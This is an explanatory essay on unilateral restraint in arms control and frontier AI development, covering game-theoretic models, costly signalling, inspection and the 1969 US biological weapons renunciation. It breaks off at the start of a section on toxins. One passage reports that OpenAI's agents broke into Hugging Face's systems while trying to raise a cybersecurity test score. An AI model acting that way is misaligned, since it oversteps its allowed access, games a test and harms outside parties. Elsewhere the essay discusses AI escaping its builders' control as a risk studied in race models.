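# When unilateral restraint on dangerous AI capabilities is matched and when it is exploited

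## What unilateral restraint is, and the ways a rival can answer it

Unilateral restraint means giving up, delaying or limiting a capability without a prior agreement that others will do the same. States have practised it with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with mixed results. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without requiring any other country to follow. The Soviet Union signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1972, but was soon secretly building what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI companies and the governments that oversee them now face a similar choice. Some have slowed down or talked of doing so, but it is unclear whether rivals will follow the first to slow down or overtake it.

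Arms control specialists usually call unilateral restraint a "unilateral initiative". *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines such initiatives as steps by one state or a group of states to reduce or eliminate weapons "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". Under this definition, a state that hopes its rival will reciprocate, or even publicly asks it to, is still acting unilaterally as long as it moves first. The definition has to be slightly broader for AI, because companies as well as states can hold back, and they often give up time rather than a weapon.

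### What an actor gives up, and on what terms

The most a state can give up is possession, as the United States did in 1969. Such restraint is more common than the history of arms races suggests. In *Paths Untaken*, a Verfassungsblog survey of technologies that governments and firms could have pursued but did not, Maas (2022) counts some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

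Halting tests limits a state less than giving up a capability. Rabia Akhtar points out in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that India and Pakistan have both refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, though no binding treaty stops them. Both have continued to modernise their forces. A promise about use limits a state even less, because it keeps the capability intact. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is one example. Another is the strategy in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), under which the United States, if it came to possess very powerful AI, would decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence with it, so that they have less reason to start a preventive war. The paper distinguishes this strategy from not building the AI at all.

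AI adds two kinds of restraint that played a smaller part in arms control. An actor can develop a capability more slowly than it could have, or it can build the capability and not release it to customers.

Some kinds of restraint are easier to reverse than others. A government that has destroyed its stocks and converted its factories needs a long time to rebuild them, while one that has only stopped testing can resume once it has a site ready. Being able to resume quickly protects the state that goes first, but it also makes its restraint less convincing. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a rival to reciprocate to choose steps that are "difficult to reverse and sufficiently costly" to show they mean it. They also list sudden reversal among the dangers of acting without a treaty.

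Restraint can also be conditional. In February 2019, the day after the United States formally announced its withdrawal from the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States maintained that Russia had already broken the treaty, and showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022. Russia declared the moratorium over in August 2025.

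A party that promises to stop once the others stop has made an offer but has not yet restrained itself. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took roughly this position when it floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company said that the other leading developers would have to take part and that there would have to be a credible way to show that they had slowed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants restraint to come first. Replying to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to China, and then negotiating hard. The pause would be unilateral,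 but if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as possible without losing.

### The possible answers

A rival can respond in at least five ways. These responses differ in how they compare with what would have happened if nobody had held back.

| Answer | What the rival does | Without the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Holds back in turn, soon and on a similar scale | It would have gone ahead |
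| Delayed or partial matching | Holds back later, or by less | It would have gone further, or for longer |
| Indifference | Carries on with its own plans and gains nothing from the restraint | It would have done the same and stood in the same place |
| Open exploitation | Takes, in plain view, an advantage that the restraint left to it | It would not have had that advantage |
| Secret exploitation | Appears to hold back, and builds out of sight | It would have had less to gain, or less chance of hiding it |

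Rivals rarely match restraint cleanly, so the second row deserves attention. Bidgood and Revill find that even successful initiatives tend to draw late or indirect answers. The BWC opened for signature almost two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and its text differed from the British draft that Nixon had endorsed.

Matching does not require goodwill either. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each starts by devoting half of its computing power to research on stronger models. When one company cuts that share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent out of self-interest alone. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three cut almost to zero. These figures are illustrations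 based on inputs Gan chose, not forecasts. When the first company makes only a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize for leading is large enough compared with what each surviving company keeps anyway, and speed up if it is smaller.

A rival can fail to match restraint without exploiting it. People often confuse the two, and the difference affects how much harm a failed initiative has done. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021), an American think tank that favours a strong nuclear deterrent, searched the record for signs that American nuclear restraint had led others to hold back, and reported "virtually no empirical evidence" of it. If that is right, it is a strong reason not to expect a match, but it doesn't show that rivals exploited the restraint. A rival that builds to its own plan whatever Washington does is indifferent, and the United States has lost nothing to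 it by refraining from something it did not need. A rival exploits restraint only if the restraint gives it something to gain: a lead, a market, a military option that the other side can no longer answer, or cover for a hidden programme.

In a race, a rival may benefit from restraint without doing anything new. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a companion model of two countries, in which the leader stops when the follower is six months behind. The follower needs twelve months to draw level, because about 81 percent of its progress initially came from knowledge spreading from the leader, and that source disappears as the gap closes. The halt therefore slows the follower too. It still catches up by continuing as before, and if it then moves ahead, it owes its lead to the leader's restraint. This counts as open exploitation, even though the follower's conduct looks exactly like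 indifference.

### The counterfactual test

Applying any of these labels requires a judgment about what the rival would have done, and what position it would have been in, if the other side had not held back.

The order of events alone seldom shows whether a rival was responding to restraint. In late 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and shortly afterwards President Vladimir Putin announced a Russian cut to between 1,500 and 2,200 (Carnegie Endowment, 2002). If Russia could not have afforded to keep more than that, Putin's announcement gave up nothing and was a case of indifference rather than matching. Similarly, a weapons programme that grows after a rival disarms may look like exploitation but have been growing already for unrelated reasons. Plans and budgets from before the announcement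 are therefore better evidence than the sequence of events, as are diaries or minutes that show officials arguing over whether to respond.

The first mover needs the same scrutiny, because an actor that does without a capability only because it cannot build it has not restrained itself. Dmitry Stefanovich, who defends the Russian missile moratorium in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, grants that one could read the lack of deployments as a lack of industrial capacity.

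Maas also warns that people remember dangerous new weapons and broken treaties better than technologies that nobody built. When a state did turn down a technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. Both tendencies make restraint look rarer than it was. Whether rivals responded well to that restraint is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

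### Why anyone holds back without a deal

States often give up capabilities that are of little use to them. By 1969 the United States had a large and more reliable nuclear arsenal, and Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little retaliatory value. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, and Maas lists many other projects that were also abandoned. Because a state gives up little through this kind of restraint, a rival can infer little about its intentions. The restraint may also leave the rival little to exploit, unless the rival values the weapon more highly.

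A capability can also endanger the people who own it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the pause lasted two weeks. A company in that position has reason to pause regardless of what its competitors do.

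Treaties also take years to negotiate and need ratification, whereas a president can order some cuts alone, as Sokov and Potter (2018) note of the American and Russian withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 and 1992. Without a treaty, two sides with very different forces can each cut what suits them. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, relays the complaint that formal talks lead states to keep weapons they would otherwise discard, to have something to trade.

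Financial and domestic political pressures, such as budget deficits, unpopular wars and scientists' petitions, also push governments toward restraint. Some actors move first because they hope others will follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his version of this a "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice, and new recruits say they joined because of it. If this works, the companies they turned down match the practice to avoid losing more recruits.

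Companies usually have mixed motives for restraint, and observers tend to assume the least flattering one. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's limits on military use of its models as a way to build a reputation that strengthens its market position. Noah Giansiracusa, an American mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he did not believe the company's talk of a slowdown was genuine. Neither view proves that the restraint is empty, because a company can benefit from a limit that also binds it. But a competitor that shares these suspicions has less reason to adopt similar limits.

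### Frontier AI, and what restraint can mean there

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* uses an expert report's definition of a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers first pretrain such a model, using many thousands of chips over a long period to fit it to an enormous body of text and other data. They then train it further to be an assistant, or an agent that carries out tasks by itself.

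Few companies can afford this. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In September 2026 they and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text with provisions for internal safety controls and outside audits but, as Gan notes, none on speed. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amodei estimates that a few months at most usually separate the American companies from one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

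These companies ration compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Gan divides its uses into serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The same chips can do all three, so a company that slows its capability research can use them for the other two. It may also lose less time than expected. In Gan's model, where compute doubles every six months, a company that halves the share of compute it uses for capability research takes 22 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

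Restraint can enter at several points:

- **Training.** Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (how far the model does what its makers intend). Amodei uses the word "pacing" for slowing capability growth without stopping it.
- **Release.** A company can finish a model and keep it to itself, or give it only to selected users.
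- **Use.** It can sell the model and refuse particular customers or purposes, such as some military ones.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check whether the company does what it says, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government centre test their models before release, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records.

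Letting in evaluators allows others to see whether a company has slowed, though it does not slow the company by itself. Outsiders can notice that a product has not appeared, but they have few other ways to tell whether a company has postponed a training run, because training happens inside private data centres. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made much the same point to Fortune (2026) about that summer's slowdowns when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

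Unilateral restraint is also harder in AI than in many of the older cases. Maas names some features that seem to have helped past restraint: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profit along the way, a single institution in charge of the technology, and public aversion to it. He finds all of them weak or missing in AI. The American army lost no customers when it gave up anthrax, but a frontier AI company that holds back a model gives up revenue, and several competitors could serve the same buyers within a few months.

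## The bargaining logic of self-restraint

A rival that sees a state or company hold back can do the same or keep building. Its choice depends on how it values the possible outcomes and whether it believes the restraint is real. Game theory reduces the outcomes to four payoffs, which the table gives from the rival's point of view in two situations.

| Outcome | Payoff | Assurance problem | Temptation |
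|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | R | 4 | 4 |
| The rival builds while the other side holds back | T | 3 | 5 |
| Both sides build | P | 2 | 2 |
| The rival holds back while the other side builds | S | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real government's or company's preferences. Only T differs between the two situations. In an assurance problem, also known as a stag hunt, the rival prefers joining the restraint to exploiting it. If T rises to 5, the rival prefers to exploit it, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma because building gives the rival a higher payoff whatever the other side does.

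### Doubt about the other side

In the assurance problem, a rival that knew the restraint was real would match it, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. But if the other side is secretly building, a rival that holds back ends up with 0. Let p be the rival's belief, as a probability, that the restraint is real. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p. The two are equal when p is 2/3, and above that the rival does better by matching. The general condition is

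p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Here P − S is what the rival loses by trusting a deceiver, and R − T is what it loses by building against a side that has really stopped.

Suppose the rival initially believes with probability 0.4 that the restraint is real, so it would build. It then sees evidence such as a tour of an emptied weapons factory, which it would see with probability 0.9 if the restraint is real and 0.3 if it is false. Multiplying these by the rival's initial beliefs gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for real restraint and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for false restraint. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), which is exactly 2/3, and the rival can match. If a deceiver could stage the same tour with probability 0.6, the figure for false restraint rises to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the belief reaches only 0.5. The rival then builds, because building is worth 2.5 and matching 2.

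To persuade the rival in this case, the evidence must be at least three times as likely under real restraint as under false restraint. A rival that starts with a 0.5 probability that the restraint is real needs evidence only twice as likely, while one that starts at 0.2 needs evidence eight times as likely. The same gesture can therefore persuade a government on fairly good terms with the first mover but fail to persuade a hostile one.

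The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why states that want only to be safe can still arm against each other. What one state does to protect itself often makes others less safe, so they arm too, and each takes the other's arming as a sign of hostility. Jervis expected cooperation to be easiest where defence has the advantage over attack and where defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A strong defence raises S because a state that trusted wrongly can survive its mistake. If S rises from 0 to 1, the belief the rival needs falls from 2/3 to 1/2. When the weapons look different, a deceiver finds it harder to produce the same evidence as an honest state.

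AI does badly on the second count, because the same model can serve a hospital or an army. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma of arms control, in which states want to curb the military uses of a technology without giving up the civilian ones. The main objection to Jervis's theory is that some states want more than safety. A rival that arms to gain something is not acting on a misunderstanding, and reassuring it may only reveal an opportunity for it to exploit.

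### Temptation, detection and harm to the builder

That is the situation in the right-hand column. Convincing the rival that the restraint is real no longer helps, because the surer it is, the surer it can be of getting 5. Two things can still stop it: the risk that others will catch it, and the risk that the capability will hurt its owner. The rival builds in secret if

T − qL − h > R

where q is the chance of detection, L is what the rival loses if others detect it, and h is the harm it expects the capability to do to itself. With L = 4 and h = 0, it builds if 5 − 4q is more than 4, so the chance of detection must exceed 25 percent to deter it. If h is 0.5, anything above 12.5 percent is enough. Once h exceeds 1, the rival has no reason to build even if nobody could ever find out.

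The loss L depends partly on how the first mover can still retaliate. If it has dismantled its own programme so thoroughly that it cannot retaliate for years, L might fall from 4 to 2, and the chance of detection would then have to exceed 50 percent when h is zero. The irreversibility that makes restraint convincing therefore also weakens the deterrent against cheating. Which effect matters more depends on whether the rival doubts the restraint or is tempted to cheat, and the first mover often does not know.

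For most weapons h is small. It is larger for biological weapons, which can infect the side that makes or uses them, and it could be larger still for AI that might escape its builder's control and harm the builder along with everyone else. A large h matters for AI because violations may be hard to detect, and a rival that fears its own creation will hold back under much weaker monitoring than one that fears only punishment.

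But h is the rival's own estimate, and it covers only the harm that the rival could avoid by holding back. If a third developer will build the same system anyway, holding back protects the rival very little. Officials may also knowingly accept the danger. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed worse.

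*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophic loss of control. If both think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, they race. If both think the harm would be large enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, both would like to pause together but neither wants to pause alone, which is the assurance problem again. In another case, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The laggard then exploits the leader's restraint, even though both face the same catastrophe.

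The model assumes that a pause removes all of the risk and that states cannot slow down instead of pausing, so its boundaries are rough. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, the model shows why the two sides' relative positions matter as well as their fears, since racing is most likely in it when the sides are nearly level.

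In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the better model gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only outcome the two can sustain. When it is high, a company gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels, they can sustain either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example, a company with a small lead slows down and lets the other catch up. If the other then slows too, both stay safe from then on. But if the leader expects the other to keep racing, it races too, because slowing would earn it slightly less (0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once).

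In this middle range, a shared danger turns competition into an assurance problem. This result depends on the assumptions that there are only two companies and that safety research progresses regardless of how much they spend on it.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also see a stag hunt between the United States and China, but for a different reason. They argue that both countries can gain from cooperation because one country's use of a model does not leave less of it for the other. This argument is more convincing for commerce than for military power, where one side's advantage can be the other's loss. Nobody can tell from the technology alone which of the two columns a given government or company is in.

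### Moving first without an agreement

Without a treaty, the two sides have to arrive at the same limit by watching each other. The economist Thomas Schelling called this tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Adversaries who cannot negotiate may still converge on a limit that stands out to both. Schelling gave the example of poison gas, where a rule of "no gas" is simple but "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. On this view, a rival is more likely to match restraint when the limit is plain and each side can see whether the other is keeping it. Giving up a whole class of weapon meets both conditions, but slowing AI research by a fifth meets neither, because no obvious line separates a fifth from a tenth and outsiders cannot see how much the research has slowed.

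The main objection is that two governments may find different lines obvious, and each wants the line that favours it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Schelling with identifying the basic trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best position. A country that leads in one weapon and trails in another will rarely see its rival's proposed stopping point as the natural one.

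The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more active procedure, Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces that it means to reduce tension and takes a series of small steps on a public schedule. It invites the other side to reciprocate but carries out each announced step even if the other side does not. The steps must be clear and verifiable, and none may weaken the state's ability to retaliate. If the other side reciprocates, the next steps become larger. If it tries to exploit them, the first side resists firmly, but no more than necessary, and then resumes the steps. Osgood predicted that a rival would eventually match restraint that continued despite early silence, because persistence would slowly reduce its suspicion.

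Small steps can add up in the belief model too. Two independent pieces of evidence, each 1.75 times as likely under real restraint as under false restraint, are together slightly stronger than the single factory tour. But if a deceiver would take the same steps just as readily, no number of them is evidence of real restraint. GRIT's chief weakness is that steps small enough to be safe are usually easy to fake. An opponent that expects hostility can dismiss each one as propaganda, and a tempted opponent can accept them all and give nothing back.

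The political scientist Robert Axelrod examined the tempted opponent in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists and others to submit computer programs to two tournaments, in which the programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. The simplest entry, "tit for tat", won both. It cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod concluded that even selfish players will match cooperation if they expect to meet again often enough and care enough about those later meetings. With the payoffs in the right-hand column, each round has to count for at least a third as much as the one before it. Otherwise, the one-off gain from exploitation outweighs the benefit of the cooperation it ends.

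Tit for tat works only if each side can see quickly and correctly what the other has done. A single misreading can start a long run of retaliation, and a side cannot retaliate against a programme it does not know about. There must also be a next round. If a government believes that the winner of an AI race will dominate permanently, the prospect of later punishment will not restrain it.

### Costly signals and reassurance

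Gestures that require little sacrifice are easy to fake, so a first mover may want to take a step that would be too burdensome for a deceiver. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs, which means committing resources up front, for example by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they back out, for instance by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits Schelling with the idea that a state gains credibility by removing its own freedom to back out.

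Fearon studied how a state shows that it is willing to fight, and his lesson does not carry over directly to restraint. Suppose the rival will hold back only if it trusts the first mover. An honest first mover, with the payoffs in the left-hand column, gains 2 by winning that trust, since it gets 4 instead of 2. A deceiver, with the payoffs in the right-hand column, gains 3, since it gets 5 instead of 2. The deceiver would therefore accept any loss that the honest state would accept to win the rival's trust, so the rival cannot tell them apart by a signal that imposes the same loss on both.

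To be credible, restraint must burden a deceiver more than an honest state. Destroying a weapons factory does this, because an honest state has no further use for the factory while a deceiver has to build another. So does a penalty for breaking the promise, because an honest state never incurs it. With these payoffs, an expected penalty of more than 1 would make a deceiver prefer to keep its word. This implies that rivals will match restraint when breaking it would bring a large loss, and will discount restraint that is burdensome to adopt but easy to break.

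Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair and tested all four in experiments. Instalment costs are incurred over time whatever the signaller does. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the signaller partly recovers them by doing as it promised. All four kinds could improve credibility when they were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. For restraint, this suggests looking for sacrifices that shrink if the state or company keeps its promise.

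Andrew Kydd applied the logic of signalling to distrust between states in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In Kydd's theory, a state does not know whether its rival wants mutual cooperation or would exploit it. The state can show its own intentions, and learn its rival's, by starting with a limited concession. The concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it just to win trust for later, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it. If such a concession exists, even quite suspicious states can cooperate. Otherwise, they stay armed, even though both might have preferred not to.

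The main problem for Kydd's theory is a patient deceiver, which may accept a large loss now for a much larger gain later. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists this among the difficulties of promising not to misuse very powerful AI. Losses today may look trivial beside what such AI could bring, and voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Intentions can also change when new people take office or when the same people come to want more as their power grows. A government's honest signal may therefore be poor evidence of the same country's intentions ten years later.

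### The risk in being inspected

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons because the inspections that would prove restraint reveal too much. A team that visits a base to check that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They point out that fear of secret cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is so rare, because states could overcome that fear by giving each other enough access.

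In their model, one state could arm and the other wants to check that it has not. The checking state needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Sometimes a range of access satisfies both requirements. If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give, no deal is possible. Without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat, because the two sides can increase monitoring until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

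The severity of the conflict depends on the weapon and the state. Warships are large and distinctive, so a rival can often count them from outside, whereas cyber weapons resemble civilian software. Inspectors would visit a few big plants to verify a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, but they could have to visit many military bases to verify a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspections are also riskier for a secretive government whose army runs the sites than for an open society where civilian firms own them.

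Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in disputes over Iraq's weapons after 1991, in diplomacy between the world wars and in Cold War negotiations. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially hawks who oppose any deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal because each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would answer the hawks' objections.

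Their theory concerns agreements, in which a state gets something in return for complying. A state that acts alone gets no such reward, but it can choose what to show. It can offer demonstrative verification, meaning evidence of its own compliance that no treaty requires, and keep the rest of the base closed. The theory suggests that a rival will accept this evidence only if the rival's own intelligence can supply most of what is missing. If it can't, an honest state's refusal to show more looks just like a deceiver's.

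### What rivals know in a race

So far, more information has mostly helped, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found nearly the opposite in an early model of competition to build powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus precautions, wins, and its precautions determine the chance that its AI works safely instead of causing a disaster for everyone. Enmity between the teams ranges from zero, where they don't mind who wins, to one, where another team's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

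When two teams have maximum enmity, and the range of possible ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know about ability. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the formulas give a 33 percent chance of disaster, because a weak team makes up for its weakness by taking risks. If both teams know both abilities, the risk is about 42 percent, because the leader knows exactly how close its rival is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

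In this last case the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity. A leader with maximum enmity and a lead of one half takes half the full precautions. The model therefore predicts that companies will take more precautions when one is well ahead or when they don't mind each other's success, and fewer when they are close and hostile. Adding competitors usually increases the danger. The result about information also has exceptions. When enmity is low and taking risks brings a large advantage, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is still the safest.

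The main objection to the model is that it leaves out luck. The team with the highest score always wins, but research is rarely that predictable. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) gave the weaker side some chance of winning. Learning about a rival can then make the race less intense if the two sides discover that they are far apart, or more intense if they discover that they are close. Public knowledge of abilities was generally safer than private knowledge, unless even a small lead almost guaranteed victory.

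Armstrong's teams also make a single choice and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can react, but only after a delay, because each sees the other's new capabilities only when they reach the market. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company that cheats can build before the other responds. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies can sustain mutual restraint only if the delay is short enough. At high levels of risk, they can sustain it however long the delay is, since neither wants the disaster.

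These results are easier to reconcile if one separates knowledge of a rival's ability from knowledge of its restraint. A leader may hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but may be able to slow down if it learns that the rival has actually done so. Outside evaluators working within a company could discover both, so what they pass on matters as much as what they see. Keeping everything secret would not solve the problem, because secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

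Theories also differ on what a rival does when it is behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology until it has caught up. That would give a leader some room to be careful, but it is hard to reconcile with the "subversion" that Roussel and colleagues describe. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. This is a reason to doubt that laggards will wait, although a laboratory game cannot establish how a government would act.

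### Hypotheses for the historical cases

Bidgood and Revill compared historical cases rather than building a model. They examined the American renunciation of biological weapons, the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1985 and the withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. They advise a state that wants a rival to reciprocate to take steps that involve sacrifice and are hard to reverse, to act when both sides are at similar stages of modernising their forces, and to build on recent arms control successes.

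The payoffs suggest why timing might matter. A state halfway through a new weapons programme has more to gain by continuing, so its T is high. After a recent success, the rival starts with more trust and needs less evidence.

To rebuild trust, Bidgood and Revill also recommend telling the rival about a move privately before announcing it publicly, so that the rival does not mistake it for propaganda. They conclude that signals of good intent work only where a fair amount of trust already exists, which limits their use in creating it. In an annex to their study, Tong Zhao adds that Moscow and Beijing are now more likely to oppose a sensible measure if Washington proposes it than if a third party does.

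These hypotheses rest on three cases, all between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Bidgood and Revill themselves warn against generalising from them. Only the 1991 withdrawals were matched promptly, and by then the two leaders knew each other well, both countries had finished modernising and the Soviet Union was short of money. Because these favourable conditions were all present at once, it is unclear from this case which of them was necessary. Rabia Akhtar doubts that the pattern fits India and Pakistan, where restraint has gained time without leading to agreements.

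The advice to take irreversible steps that require sacrifice suits a rival that doubts the first mover's sincerity, but it may fail against one that believes the first mover and sees an opportunity to exploit its restraint. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme even though the United States had destroyed its own stocks.

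## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1972

By 1969 the American army had tested biological weapons on land and at sea and had calculated that it could mount a large-scale attack with them, but the government had not settled what they were for.

Most of the public anger that forced a decision concerned chemicals. American forces in Vietnam used tear gas to drive enemy soldiers into the open and herbicides to strip away the vegetation that hid them. The Soviet Union denounced this at the United Nations as a crime against humanity. At home, the army's open-air tests of the nerve agent VX and its dumping of chemical weapons at sea caused scandals. Bidgood and Revill report that 5,000 scientists signed one petition for a full review of policy. Critics condemned biological weapons along with chemical ones, partly because officials themselves grouped the two together as "CBW".

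Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, expected the criticism to grow. On 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate study by the National Security Council (NSC), and Kissinger ordered one on 28 May, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). Laird also wanted to keep chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He later told the council that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical weapons, and that the United States was close to losing its chemical capability. On this reasoning, giving up biological weapons would help the country keep its chemical ones.

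### What the review found

The President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that biological weapons acted slowly, were unreliable in the field, had unpredictable effects and stored poorly. It saw little use for them on the battlefield and only limited value in deterrence or retaliation. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to act on the committee's advice to renounce the weapons, stop buying material for them and destroy the stocks. DuBridge also wanted extensive publicity for any such decision, because inconsistent policy had left what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

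The *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, written that month and since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, took a similar view of the weapons. Its main argument was that biological retaliation would be slow. A country under biological attack might not notice until people fell ill. It would then have to work out who was responsible, deliver its own agents and wait for them to infect the enemy. DuBridge later put the incubation period at perhaps two weeks, with another two weeks needed to retaliate. The staff thought the weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. Agents that only made people ill had no obvious use except in a first strike against a poorly defended enemy that could not escalate.

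Kissinger chaired a ninety-minute discussion of the draft study on 30 October and sent it back for rewriting, as the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) records. The version that went to Nixon offered four choices: keep a full arsenal, keep only the incapacitating agents, keep research for both attack and defence, or keep research for defence alone. Kissinger and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) supported the last option.

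The minutes of the council's meeting on 18 November are in Mauroni's document collection, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons. He said that they cost only $7 million a year, that it would be a catastrophe if the country could not respond to an attack, and that nobody could easily check what an enemy had. But after DuBridge questioned the weapons' value for retaliation, Wheeler conceded that the Chiefs cared less about them than about chemical weapons and would like a minimal research programme for defence. Laird then said that biological weapons were no deterrent and that the United States should renounce them.

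Nobody at the meeting knew much about the Soviet programme. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had prepared to open his briefing by saying that American knowledge of it was "very limited". Nixon remarked, "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs." The advisers who favoured renunciation did not need to know more, because their case rested on American nuclear forces and would hold even if Moscow kept its weapons. But the threat of nuclear retaliation could deter the Soviet Union only from using biological weapons, not from building them.

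### The announcement and the question of toxins

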